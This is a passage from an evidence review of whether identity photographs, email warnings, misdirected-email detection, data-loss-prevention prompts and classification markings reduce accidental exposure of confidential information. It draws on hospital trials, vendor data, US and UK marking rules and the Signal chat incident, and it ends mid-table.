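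After adjusting for differences between patients, clinicians and working conditions, Salmasian and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.57, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.61. The unadjusted figure was 0.72. Adjustment strengthened the association, which is unusual. A reasonable explanation is that staff were less likely to photograph the sickest patients, and clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with those patients, perhaps because they gave them more attention. The group without photographs therefore included more patients at low risk of a mix-up, so the unadjusted figure understated the benefit of the photographs.

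The study was not randomised, and adjustment can account only for differences the researchers recorded. For example, a patient calm enough to be photographed may also be easier to keep track of. When Salmasian and colleagues included all 27.6 million orders across the hospital, the odds ratio was 0.77, a smaller effect.

Rzewnicki and colleagues found a similar association in three children's hospitals in the southeastern United States. Between January 2020 and July 2022, clinicians there completed 3,414,770 ordering sessions, of which 944 contained a retract-and-reorder event. The adjusted odds ratio for such an event with a photograph was 0.60 (interval 0.48 to 0.75).

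The relative effect was about as large as in Boston, but the absolute benefit was much smaller because errors were rarer. The unadjusted counts were about 30 events per 100,000 sessions without a photograph and 16 with one, or one fewer event for every 7,000 sessions. In Boston, there was one fewer for every 610 sessions. The children's hospitals did not photograph babies under six months, so the study could not show whether photographs help with these patients, who are the hardest to tell apart.

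The trends over time don't match the use of photographs well in either study. The share of Boston orders with a photograph rose by about two percentage points a month during the campaign. Given the difference of 53 events per 100,000 between orders with and without a photograph, the overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 each month, but the reported fall was only 0.19. In the children's hospitals, the overall rate fell by 24% after the full introduction, which is more than photographs would easily explain. If a photograph cuts events by 40%, about 60% of sessions would have needed one to produce that fall, but only 17% had one over the whole study. Other things were probably changing in both places.

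A randomised trial has since supported the main result. According to its registry entry, Montefiore Einstein's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors*, clinicians on one of the trial's two record systems saw either no photograph, a photograph in the banner, a photograph inside a pop-up identity check, or both. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US government's healthcare research agency AHRQ, reports that all three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly, and adding the pop-up to the banner brought only a small further reduction that could have been due to chance. AHRQ's account gives no effect sizes. These results weaken the case for interrupting clinicians when a photograph is already on the screen, though they don't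 prove that the banner and the pop-up work equally well.

A photograph may succeed where a browser's lock icon failed partly because recognising a face takes hardly any effort. A clinician who has just left an elderly man's bedside can see that the banner shows a young woman without reading anything. Users had to know what the lock icon meant and remember to look for it, whereas clinicians already look at the banner. Rzewnicki and colleagues could not confirm that anyone in their own study had looked at the photographs, but they cite eye-tracking research in which clinicians used mainly the banner to check a patient's identity.

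### Allowing only one open record

If clinicians place orders in the wrong record after switching between several, a simple remedy would be to let them open only one at a time. American guidance recommended this in 2016, based mostly on expert opinion and interviews.

*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial of 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system. The trial limited 1,669 of them to one open record at a time and let the other 1,687 open up to four. Over 4,486,631 ordering sessions, the limit did not reduce the proportion with a wrong-patient order.

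The trial was large, but clinicians who could open four records still placed most of their orders with only one open, so the two groups often worked in the same way. The result shows that the rule did little good in practice. It is weaker evidence on whether having several records open is itself dangerous.

Weatherford and colleagues also report that clinicians told researchers they got around such limits by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. A rule meant to prevent slips therefore encouraged deliberate shortcuts, and borrowing a login is itself a security breach. The updated American guidance drops the limit and strongly recommends photographs.

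One likely reason the limit failed is that it gave clinicians no new information. A clinician who closes one record and opens another after an interruption can still forget which patient she was ordering for, and the screen looks the same as it would without the limit.

### Specific information and confidential files

The measures that worked in hospitals all showed the clinician information about the patient whose record was open. None was a general instruction to be careful, like the warning that failed to stop Dutch shoppers from giving away their bank details. A clinician who has the wrong record open already agrees that she should check the patient, but she needs to see a fact that conflicts with her belief about whose record it is.

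Specific information can help staff avoid the wrong record even without a warning. Hospitals often register babies under temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson", so a ward's list can contain several that look nearly the same. When an intensive care unit for newborns switched to names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. This was also a before-and-after comparison.

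Specific details are not enough if people can ignore them. The one-click check displayed the right name, gender and age but prevented only about a sixth of events. None of these trials compared specific details with a generic reminder, so the advantage of specific details is inferred from several studies.

The hospital results suggest that having the payroll clerk type an unexpected recipient's name would prevent more errors than having her click to confirm it. A photograph would help if she knows what her intended recipient looks like, as she often would with a colleague but seldom with an outside auditor.

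However, the hospital trials are evidence about slips but almost no evidence about ignorance of the rules. A doctor is normally allowed to treat both the patient she meant and the one she picked by mistake, so the only question is which of them she intended. Staff who share confidential material often also need to know whether the intended recipient may have it at all. The new employee who forwards a file to a contractor has chosen the person he meant, and a photograph of the contractor would only confirm his choice.

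A clinician can also breach privacy by reading the wrong patient's record, but the retract-and-reorder measure does not count this if she closes the record without ordering anything. Salmasian and colleagues think that photographs may reduce this kind of error too, but they did not measure it.

Mistaken orders in a hospital are also easier to undo than misdirected emails. The clinician can cancel an order, and a nurse or pharmacist may question one that does not fit the patient's condition. An email sent to an outside address usually cannot be recalled, and the recipient may never mention it. A prompt that only makes a doctor notice her error a minute sooner may therefore add little, since she would have cancelled the order anyway, but a prompt that makes a clerk notice an error before pressing "Send" could prevent a disclosure.

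An organisation could adapt the hospital method to test whether its own prompts work. Some email programs hold a sent message briefly so that the user can withdraw it. The organisation could get a rough rate of near misses by counting the messages that senders withdraw and then send to a different person within a few minutes. Interviews soon afterwards could establish how many were real errors, as they did for clinicians.

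## Do warnings keep staff from exposing confidential data?

Monitoring software can detect a nurse who looks up a neighbour's record by checking whether she is on the team treating that neighbour. In a trial, a large academic medical centre emailed warnings to staff whom its software had caught this way (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*).

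### Warning staff who have already opened a record

From January to July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. On the night of the access, 219 of them received an email stating that the centre had identified them as opening a patient's record with no known work purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

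| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average accesses per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The warning cut the share of staff who did it again by 95%. Typing in a patient's details reduced wrong-patient orders by much less.

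The email could not prevent the first access, however, because that access triggered it. If the first access counts too, the reduction is

1 − 1.02 / 2.45 = 0.58,

or 58%. The number of patients affected changed even less. Since 313 of the 326 repeats in the unwarned group involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, those 225 employees went on to open the records of at most 13 more patients. The email mainly stopped people from going back to a record they had already seen.

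The trial also provides little evidence about accidents. Investigators later confirmed that every access was a violation, meaning that it was neither for work nor authorised by the patient, but this doesn't show whether the employees meant to break the rule.

Slips are unlikely to explain most of the difference. The 90 unwarned employees who repeated the access did so an average of 3.6 more times each, nearly always to the same patient's record. Someone who clicks on the wrong name in a list would rarely pick the same wrong patient four times. The employees were more plausibly looking up a relative or a colleague, and the centre did not allow staff to open the records of family, friends or coworkers without prior written authorisation.

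Some employees may not have known that rule. A nurse who checks her mother's test results might think that her mother's spoken consent is enough, and the email would correct her. A nurse who looks up a colleague out of curiosity would learn from the same email that her employer had caught her. Jiang and colleagues' results cannot separate the effect of teaching employees the rule from the effect of telling them they were caught. Slips were probably more common among the 135 unwarned employees who never repeated the access than among those who did, but the email could not have prevented repeats in a group that had none.

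The threat of being caught may account for much of the effect. A fixed "Confidential" label on the record would not have told staff that anyone had noticed them. Some warned employees may also have looked another way, such as by asking a colleague or borrowing a login, which the system would not have counted as a repeat by the same person. There is no evidence that this happened, but clinicians elsewhere borrowed logins to get around the limit on open records.

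It is unclear how the centre chose who received the email. Jiang and colleagues call their study a "nonrandomized controlled trial" but also write that the centre "randomly selected" the employees it warned. The trial is registered as randomised, according to Veeva's copy of the registration. Jiang and colleagues do not compare the two groups' jobs or departments, which would have helped show whether the groups were alike at the start. The methods section also contains an unrelated sentence about the Medicaid costs of non-profit and for-profit hospitals.

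One of the three authors, Culbertson, worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals, so he had a commercial interest in the result. The gap between 2% and 40% is too large to be explained by chance or by modest differences between the groups. The trial is good evidence that a prompt, personal warning deters repeated snooping, at least for a few months, but weak evidence about the payroll clerk, who needs a warning before her first mistake and has no wish to repeat it.

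### Predicting the wrong recipient

The hospital's software could check each access against a list of who was treating whom. An email program seldom has a list of who should receive a given message, so it has to estimate this from the sender's earlier mail. In *Preventing Information Leaks in Email*, Carvalho and Cohen (2007) proposed looking this way for the recipient who fits a message least well.

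Suppose the payroll clerk writes to two colleagues about salaries and accidentally picks Martin in sales instead of Martina in finance. The method works roughly as follows:

1. It finds the 30 earlier messages whose wording is most like the new one, and gives each recipient a score based on how often that person appears among them. Martina scores well and Martin badly.
2. It adds how often the clerk writes to each recipient and hears from them, and how often the recipients have appeared together on earlier messages.
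3. It checks whether another contact with a similar address would fit the message better than the person she chose.
4. A program trained on earlier messages combines these clues, ranks the recipients and picks out the least likely one.

Training such a program takes many examples of misdirected email, and companies rarely publish theirs. Carvalho and Cohen therefore made their own from emails that an American regulator had released while investigating Enron, the failed energy company. They took real messages from 20 employees and added one wrong recipient to each. Where possible, they chose someone whose address began with the same three letters as a real recipient's, to imitate an autocomplete mistake.

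| Method | Share of wrong recipients identified |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 41% |
| Wording of the message | 56% |
| Wording, and how often the two people write to each other | 80% |
| All the clues | 81% |

The sender's habits were much more useful than the wording. The method also doesn't check whether a message is confidential, so it would flag an unusual recipient on a lunch invitation just as it would on a payroll file.

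Carvalho and Cohen's method for identifying wrong recipients did worse on real accidents than on invented mistakes. They searched the Enron emails for apologies containing words such as "sorry" and "mistake", and found two leaks they could test. In 100 attempts on each message, the method never identified the wrong recipient. Both emails had gone to people the sender had never written to or heard from, whereas all the invented mistakes involved existing contacts.

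They then retrained the program with some invented mistakes that involved unknown addresses. After that, it identified the wrong recipient about 90% of the time in one message, which had 20 recipients. In the other message, four of the 44 recipients were new to the sender, and the program could only guess among them, so it was right 25% of the time. Retraining lowered its success on the invented mistakes from 81% to 76%.

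The test also left out emails with no mistakes, which are the most common kind. Every test message contained exactly one mistake, and the program always flagged one suspected mistake, so the 81% doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms. Carvalho and Cohen acknowledge this and suggest that a real system could warn the sender only when its confidence was high enough.

A rough calculation shows how much false alarms would matter. Tessian's *11 Examples of Data Breaches Caused By Misdirected Emails* (2021) claims that an organisation with 1,000 employees sends at least 800 emails to the wrong person each year. Tessian sells email security software, so the figure may be too high. Suppose it is right, and that each employee sends 10,000 emails a year, which is an invented number. If a system caught 80% of the misdirected emails and wrongly questioned only 1% of the others, it would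 produce

0.80 × 800 = 640 correct warnings and

0.01 × 9,999,200 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

About one warning in 157 would be correct. Each employee would see roughly two warnings a week and, in most years, no more than one correct warning.

Another weakness of ranking the recipients is that it needs at least two of them. If the clerk sends the salary file to Martin alone, there is nobody to compare him with. Google's "Got the Wrong Bob" also worked only on group emails. Kalyan and Chandrasekaran proposed instead comparing details such as the greeting and the size of the attachment with earlier emails between the same two people, which could in principle flag a single recipient.

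Balasubramanyan, Carvalho and Cohen next tried leak detection on people writing real emails. CutOnce, the extension they presented in 2008 for the Thunderbird email program, warned about unlikely recipients and suggested people the sender might have forgotten. *Suggest Recipients in Gmail* (Dredze, 2009) names their paper as one source of the idea behind a Gmail feature that suggested extra recipients.

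The CutOnce team recorded how people used the extension and described the early results as promising. Carvalho (2011), in *User Study*, lists questions that earlier tests left open, including whether such methods really catch leaks and how often leaks occur. Usage records can answer these questions only in part. A sender who removes a recipient after a warning may have been about to notice the error anyway, or may have decided that a correct recipient didn't need the message. To count the accidents that a warning prevents, researchers would need a comparison group that doesn't see it, as in the hospital ordering trials.

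An email program can detect some accidents just by counting addresses, without predicting anything. Thunderbird's developers added an optional warning that appears when a message has many visible recipients and suggests using bcc instead. Mozilla's *Implement optional warning/confirmation prompt when sending bulk mail to many recipients* shows that the request had been open for about 16 years. The sender can correct the error by moving the addresses to the bcc field. The warning would not help the clerk, because her mistake involved only one wrong address.

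### Sensitivity labels and data-loss-prevention messages

Widely used office software mostly checks what a message contains and whether it is going outside the organisation instead. A sensitivity label is a marking that the software stores with a file. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for labelled or sensitive material and applies the organisation's rules to it.

Microsoft's *Empowering employee self-service with guardrails* (2024) describes the company's own four labels: Highly confidential, Confidential, General and Public. The people who run a shared workspace choose its default label, and Microsoft recommends that files inherit it so that employees don't have to label each one. Staff can still apply labels by hand. Software also scans for unprotected passwords and other sensitive information, and alerts a team that can apply a stricter label or tell the employee to fix the problem.

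Microsoft's labels also control access, whether or not anyone reads them. In a workspace marked Confidential, for example, the software turns off sharing with guests. Microsoft does not report how often its staff notice the labels or whether accidental exposures have become rarer.

When a DLP rule finds a problem, it can respond in several ways. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* describes these options for its office programs:

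| Response | What the employee sees | Can the employee go ahead alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that the content conflicts with a policy | Yes |
| Block with override | A block that the employee can lift, sometimes only by giving a business reason | Yes |
| Full block | A message that the software has prevented the action | No |

Microsoft gives an example with three rules for sharing files that contain personal data. When an employee shares a file inside the organisation, fewer than five items of personal data trigger a notice, and more than five trigger a block that the employee can override by giving a reason. If the employee shares a file with more than five items outside the organisation, they cannot override the block.

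None of the three rules covers a file with fewer than five items that is sent outside the organisation. An email with one patient's diagnosis could reach a stranger without the sender seeing any message, although Microsoft's stated aim in the example is that personal data should never leave. The number of items is a poor guide to harm when a single record can be highly sensitive. An organisation could easily add a fourth rule for smaller files, but a low threshold would also produce more false alarms.

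The default message above the draft is vague. It reads "Your email conflicts with a policy in your organization" whether the rule notifies the sender or blocks the email. The sender has to work out whether the problem is the attachment, the text or the recipient, much like the people who saw a phishing banner and could not find the bad link. Organisations can write their own message of up to 256 characters, but it cannot automatically include details such as the file name.

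In the desktop versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, employees can also turn off messages that only give notice. Messages about blocks still appear.

Outlook, Microsoft's email program, offers a more specific warning. According to Microsoft, a pop-up appears before a labelled message goes out and can show which recipients have addresses outside the trusted domains (the domain is the part after the @ sign). Administrators can set it to warn the sender, ask for a justification or block the message.

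By default, Outlook sends the message as soon as the user clicks "Send", without waiting for the DLP check to finish. The DLP service still evaluates the message and can block it, but a sender who clicks quickly may miss the chance to correct it herself. An organisation can make Outlook wait for the result. If the check then exceeds the time limit, the user can skip it by clicking "Send anyway", unless the administrator has set Outlook to hold the message until the check finishes.

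A pop-up warning can help a new employee who forwards a confidential file to a contractor because he doesn't know the rule. The software can detect the mistake because the file is labeled and the recipient is outside the company, and the warning explains the rule. It doesn't help a payroll clerk who selects Martin instead of Martina, because both have company addresses and the software treats both as trusted. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule that restricts the file to a named group would catch this error if Martin were outside the group, but someone has to set up the group and keep it current.

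A rule that blocks all outside transfers would block a clerk's legitimate emails to outside auditors. If administrators add the auditors' domain to the trusted list, she can email them normally, but the software won't warn her if she mistakenly sends them another client's file.

### What the field data can show

There is less research on accidental leaks than on attacks. In *Investigating the leakage of sensitive personal and organisational information in email headers*, Nurse, Erola and colleagues observe that work on email security has concentrated on malicious incoming mail and deliberate data theft. Companies that sell data loss prevention software have large records of how employees respond to warnings, but they have an interest in showing that their products work.

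One such company, Cyberhaven, analysed data on 3 million workers. *Improve security with instant feedback* (Galbraith, 2024) reports that risky behaviour was 73% lower after companies introduced warnings and 88% lower after they introduced blocks. The analysis covered 20 days before each change and 60 days after it. Behaviour did not change at companies that alerted their security teams but not their employees.

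These are a vendor's marketing figures, and the comparison has several weaknesses. The companies chose their own policies, so those that introduced warnings may have differed in other ways from those that only monitored staff. "Risky behaviour" includes deliberate theft and shortcuts taken knowingly, as well as accidents. If an employee switched to moving files by a route the software did not cover, that would also have counted as an improvement.

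Galbraith attributes part of the fall to employees realising that someone was watching them. The hospital email probably had a similar effect, which would be strongest among people who knew they were breaking a rule. A clerk who believes she has chosen the right Martin has no reason to act differently because her employer is watching.

The difference between the figures for warnings and blocks, 73% and 88%, understates how many more of the detected transfers the blocks prevented. Both figures count how often employees triggered a rule, but an employee could still complete the transfer after a warning, whereas a block stopped every attempt it detected.

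None of the studies above tested in a controlled trial whether a prompt reduces accidental transfers of confidential files. Neither Microsoft's documentation nor Cyberhaven's analysis reports how often employees heed the messages they see. The case for DLP prompts therefore rests largely on the hospital ordering trials, in which clinicians made a similar slip but usually could cancel it.

Organisations could learn more from their own records, since Microsoft's software logs employees' reasons for overriding a block and their reports of false alarms. But an override rate alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 prompts appear, 20 of them on real mistakes, and employees override 900. The 100 messages they stop could include all 20 mistakes, or only about two if employees stop messages at random. The override rate is 90% in both cases, so the organisation would have to check a sample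 of the overridden messages to estimate how many should not have been sent.

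## Do classification markings prevent mishandling?

The new employee who forwarded a file to a contractor did not know that contractors could not have it. Governments put this kind of information on the documents themselves. *Marking*, an older US Defense Department regulation, describes marking as the main way to tell holders of classified information how to protect it. The six purposes it lists include alerting holders to classified information, identifying exactly which parts need protection and warning of special limits on access. All six are about informing people, so they address ignorance more than slips.

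### Reading a marked page

The current American rules are in *Identification and Markings*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The table shows a fictional page, dated 3 May 2026, that follows these rules.

| On the page | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| SECRET//NOFORN (top and bottom) | At least one paragraph is Secret, and no foreign national may receive the page |
| (U) The depot opens at 0700. | This paragraph is unclassified |
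| (C) It holds 40 spare engines. | This paragraph is Confidential |
| (S//NF) A convoy will move them on 12 May. | This paragraph is Secret and closed to foreign nationals |
| Classified By: Ann Lee, Chief, Supply Branch | Who made the decision |
| Reason: 1.4(a) | The information concerns military plans, weapons systems or operations |
| Declassify On: 20260513 | The classification ends on 13 May 2026, the day after the move |

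The United States classifies information at three levels, according to how much its disclosure could damage national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

The marking at the top of a page has to match the most sensitive paragraph, so one Secret sentence makes the whole page Secret. Markings on each paragraph show which ones need that protection. They let a clerk writing a leaflet for visitors copy an unclassified opening time from a Secret page. With only the top marking, she would have to treat the opening time as Secret too.

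People must reapply these marks when they reuse the information. Someone who puts the convoy's date into a new memo must copy its marking, name the source on a "Derived From" line and carry over the declassification date. Someone who forwards an email must make sure that the marking covers the whole chain, including attachments. Databases are harder to mark because each search can return a different mix of classification levels. If the system cannot work out the correct marking, the output must carry the highest level in the database and a warning that parts of it may be less sensitive.

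The United Kingdom also has three levels, but the lowest, OFFICIAL, is much broader. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), it covers most of the information the public sector and its partners create, send or receive. The marking therefore gives a reader little reason to treat one document differently from another, much like the EXTERNAL tag on a hospital's email. Staff add -SENSITIVE to OFFICIAL information not meant for publication that would interest journalists, activists or hostile parties. SECRET and TOP SECRET are for material whose loss could threaten lives or seriously damage the country.

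British staff can also add more specific handling instructions. HMG USE ONLY keeps information inside government departments. RECIPIENTS ONLY restricts it to named people, and the information's creator should control any further sharing. UK EYES ONLY restricts access by nationality, and staff can use it only on SECRET and TOP SECRET material. A British version of the invented page might read "SECRET - RECIPIENTS ONLY - UK EYES ONLY".

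The new employee would have learned what he needed to know from instructions like these, but they would not have shown the payroll clerk that she had picked the wrong name.

### Why incident counts cannot isolate the marking

Comparing how often marked and unmarked documents are mishandled would not isolate the effect of the marking, because a high marking always comes with other protections. In Britain, SECRET information must be kept on secure networks with dedicated equipment, and staff need a security check for regular access. For OFFICIAL information, they need only a standard pre-employment check. People responsible for a compromise can be disciplined, lose their clearance or, in serious cases, be prosecuted.

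If SECRET documents leaked less often than OFFICIAL ones, the reason could be the markings, the rooms and networks in which staff handle the documents, or the threat of punishment. The fairest comparison would be between marked documents and equally secret unmarked ones handled under the same conditions, but the rules that require markings prevent it.

Incident counts can also mislead in the other direction, because markings make accidents easier to recognise. Suppose a department misdirects 100 documents a year and staff report 20 of them. New markings prevent 30 of these accidents, and staff now recognise and report half of the remaining 70. Reports rise from 20 to 35 although accidents have fallen by 30%. A department that judged the markings by its incident log would wrongly conclude that they had increased accidents.

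Official inspections avoid some of these problems, but they mostly check whether documents have the right header, which is easy to see. To find out whether the header changed what readers did, inspectors would have to watch readers or compare the transfers they made with and without it.

The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the American classification system, narrowed its inspections for a related reason. In its 2019 report, the director wrote that the office had spent too much time on areas that did not need close oversight or did too little to improve agencies' programmes. It would focus instead on what most affected the protection and proper sharing of information. The director was assessing inspections in general and did not conclude that markings fail.

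British handling instructions would allow a better test. According to the Cabinet Office, they neither change a document's classification nor add technical protection, so they can only work by changing what readers do. A department could randomly assign half its offices to mark files that outsiders may not have with HMG USE ONLY, then count how often each group emailed such files to outside addresses. Both groups would work under the same rules and sanctions, so a difference in accidents would be good evidence of the label's effect.

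### How often markings are missing or wrong

A marking can only influence a reader if somebody has applied it. The best figures on whether people apply markings concern controlled unclassified information (CUI), a US category for material that is not secret but still needs protection, such as medical, personnel and contracting records. CUI replaced various agency labels, including the Defense Department's "For Official Use Only" (FOUO).

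A CUI document needs "CUI" at the top and bottom. It also needs a block on its first page that identifies the office it came from, the type of information, and any limit on who may receive it. One such limit, NOCON, bars sharing the document with contractors, which is what the new employee needed to see.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) checked 300 documents from nine parts of the department. It found that 139 (46%) had no controlled unclassified information (CUI) header and footer, and 145 (48%) had no CUI designation indicator block. Only 26 documents had faulty paragraph marks, but these marks are optional for CUI, and several units did not use them at all.

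Of the 139 missing headers, 109 came from three units: an Army support command, a Navy carrier strike group and an Air Force intelligence wing. In these units, 87% of the sampled documents lacked the header and footer, compared with 17% in the other six. Officials at all three partly blamed databases, forms or templates that still produced the old FOUO marking. Readers of those documents may therefore still have seen a warning, though an outdated one.

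Lack of training does not explain the pattern. At the Army command, 42 of 44 sampled staff had a current CUI training certificate, yet all 44 sampled documents lacked the header and footer. At the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, 10 of 45 staff had no current certificate, yet only one of 43 documents lacked the header and footer. The auditors did not match documents to the staff who wrote them, so the figures compare only units. They still suggest that a correct template can matter more than a course. The auditors recommended department-wide software that would fill in the markings.

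Officials also said that some staff forgot to mark documents and others did not know that drafts prepared before a decision needed marking. A marking meant to inform readers therefore depends on an author who knows the rule and remembers to apply it.

Marking was worse in emails. The auditors picked a random date for each of 370 people and had administrators search the emails sent that day for terms such as "CUI" and "FOUO" and the names of particular programmes. The search found 31 emails containing controlled information, and 27 of them lacked the header and footer. The sample is small, and the search probably missed the worst cases, because it could not find sensitive emails that used none of those terms.

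The department's own figures are far lower. The DoD CUI Program publishes error rates that the department's components report after reviewing their own documents. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) compares those rates with what its inspectors found:

| Who checked | What they checked | No valid block |
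|---|---|---|
| Components, 2023 | 48,621 documents | 9% |
| Components, 2024 | 26,033 documents | 11% |
| Inspector General, 2023 audit | 300 documents | 48% |
| Inspector General, 2026 advisory | 40 types of document | 70% |

The last figure includes documents that still had the FOUO marking. It also covers only documents that the inspectors had collected during four evaluations of military support for Ukraine, and they counted recurring documents of the same kind as one type. The 2023 sample was not statistical either, so neither figure gives a rate for the whole department. But a gap between about 10% and about 50% is hard to explain by sampling alone. Units that grade their own work may be lenient, or may mostly review finished documents that someone has already checked.

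These figures measure how well authors applied markings, but not how many documents went to the wrong person or whether correctly marked documents were safer.

### Does overclassification make people ignore markings?

Officials can also mark too much material. Justice Potter Stewart warned about this in 1971, when the US Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He argued that when everything is classified, nothing is, and that cynical or careless people will then disregard the system.

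His argument resembles the explanation that browser users so often overrode certificate warnings because many were false alarms. An official who keeps seeing SECRET on material she has already read in a newspaper may well take the next stamp less seriously. The American rule for databases makes some unnecessary marking unavoidable, since it can put the highest level on output that contains nothing secret.

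Staff similarly overuse restrictions on who may receive a document. In the 2026 advisory, only 12 of the 40 types of document had a proper block, and all 12 limited who could receive them. Eight were limited to federal employees, in some cases along with contractors. The inspectors thought that staff might be choosing these limits by default, partly because the official guidance was contradictory. One training aid suggested that the limits allowed sharing with Congress, while the formal definitions excluded Congress. The department agreed to revise its guidance so that staff would add a limit only when they had a reason to.

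Yet the inspectors worried that people would obey these markings and keep information from colleagues or members of Congress who were entitled to it. The Cabinet Office similarly tells staff to put FOR PUBLIC RELEASE on the released copy of a cleared document, so that others do not waste money protecting it. Both bodies assume that unnecessary markings still influence readers, whereas Stewart feared that readers would come to ignore them. Each view could be right about different people. A junior employee may obey every stamp because breaking a rule could end her career, while a senior official who sees hundreds a week may rely on his own judgement.

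The components' own reviews also give some reason to doubt that unnecessary markings are common enough to make readers stop taking markings seriously, at least for CUI. In 2024 the components reported that 3% of documents had a CUI marking they did not need, while 5% contained CUI but had no marking. If those numbers are accurate, readers seldom see an unnecessary CUI marking. But the same reviews gave much lower figures for missing blocks than the inspectors did, so they may understate this error too. They also cover unclassified material, so they do not measure how often officials mark documents SECRET without good reason.

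A secrecy label can also make information seem better. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments on foreign policy. Participants gave more weight to information they believed was secret, and they rated government documents more highly when the researchers described them as secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions that were supposedly based on secret information.

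The experiments are evidence that people notice such labels and that the labels alter their judgement, but they did not measure whether people handle secret documents more carefully. Someone who thinks a document is especially valuable might guard it more closely, or might be more eager to tell a colleague about it. If the effect also occurs among officials, overclassification would do further harm, because an unnecessary stamp could lead them to trust a weak report.

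### The Signal group chat

A reader can retype the contents of a marked page somewhere else without the marking. A well-documented example began on the evening of 14 March 2025, when the commander of US Central Command sent an email over a classified network about air strikes planned for the next day against Houthi forces in Yemen. The email was for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It had SECRET//NOFORN at the top and bottom, but its individual paragraphs were unmarked. Hegseth's information packet the next morning included a copy with the marking on every page.

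At 11:44 that morning, about two hours before the first strikes, Hegseth sent a message from his personal phone to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The message listed types of aircraft and when they would launch and strike. The chat had 19 members, including the editor of *The Atlantic*. According to the magazine, the President's National Security Advisor had invited him.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) compared the message with the commander's email and concluded that Hegseth had substantially restated details from it. Both contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security). But the chat message, as *The Atlantic* published it, had no marking. A chat member who had not seen the email could not tell from the message that Central Command had classified those details as SECRET, or that it had barred foreign nationals from receiving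 them.

Hegseth declined an interview but gave the inspectors a written statement in July 2025. He acknowledged receiving the classified email and wrote that, as an official with the power to classify and declassify information, he had taken "non-specific general details" from it that he judged either unclassified or safe to declassify. He said he used these details to write an "unclassified summary" for the other members of the chat.

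The inspectors accepted that Hegseth had the authority to decide how the department's information should be classified, but they also recorded facts that cast some doubt on his account. Central Command's classification guide treats the movement of aircraft in operations as SECRET. An official there told the inspectors in April that, to the official's knowledge, nobody had asked to declassify the information and it was still classified. Department rules also require staff to mark information as declassified before they handle it as unclassified.

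The inspectors concluded that Hegseth had broken a different rule, a department instruction, by using a personal phone and an unapproved app for nonpublic information, and that this could have endangered personnel and the mission. His spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025), a defence news site, rejected that description and quoted the inspectors' finding.

If Hegseth's account is right, he knew how the email was classified and decided that the details did not need that protection. He would then have acted deliberately, so the message would not show whether people overlook or misunderstand markings. Even if his account is doubtful, there is no evidence that the message was a slip.

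Nobody can know whether marking the email's paragraphs would have changed what Hegseth sent, but it would have shown which details Central Command considered secret. Without those marks, under the rules, everything in the email counts as SECRET//NOFORN, including any harmless remarks, and anyone summarising it has to work out alone which details are secret. The inspectors recommended that the command review its marking procedures, and closed the recommendation after the command showed that it already trained staff in paragraph marking.

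The journalist's presence in the chat looks more like an accident, and the inspectors describe his inclusion as a mistake. Adding the wrong person to a group is much the same error as the payroll clerk's, except that every later message also reaches the wrong person. A SECRET marking on Hegseth's message might have prompted another member to object to his posting it there, but it would not have shown them that one of the 19 names on the list was a journalist's.

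## What happens when a label is missing or wrong?

Because the message had no marking, some members of the Signal chat may have assumed that the strike details weren't secret. People who are used to seeing labels on restricted material may treat a missing label as permission. Labelling could then make people more likely to accidentally mishandle the restricted items it misses.

### What people infer from a missing warning

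*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people believe unlabelled news headlines more when other headlines carry warnings. Fact-checkers can examine only some false stories, so most false headlines never get a warning.

When some headlines carry warnings, a headline may have none because nobody checked it or because a fact-checker found it to be true. A reader who cannot tell which should trust it slightly more than she would if no headlines had warnings.

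Suppose that 50 of an office's 1,000 documents are restricted and that labelling catches 40 of them. A document picked at random has a 5% chance of being restricted, but an unlabelled one has a chance of only about 1% (10 in 960). A clerk who takes less care with unlabelled documents will usually be right, but she will also take less care with the 10 restricted documents that labelling missed.

In their first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, labelled headlines scored 0.187 and unlabelled false ones scored 0.229. The increase from 0.220 to 0.229 was statistically significant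 but very small.

Their second experiment used a more conspicuous warning, the word FALSE stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content on social media, said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw FALSE on three-quarters of the false headlines, and another saw those warnings plus TRUE on three-quarters of the true ones.

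| Headline | No labels | FALSE labels only | FALSE and TRUE labels |
|---|---|---|---|
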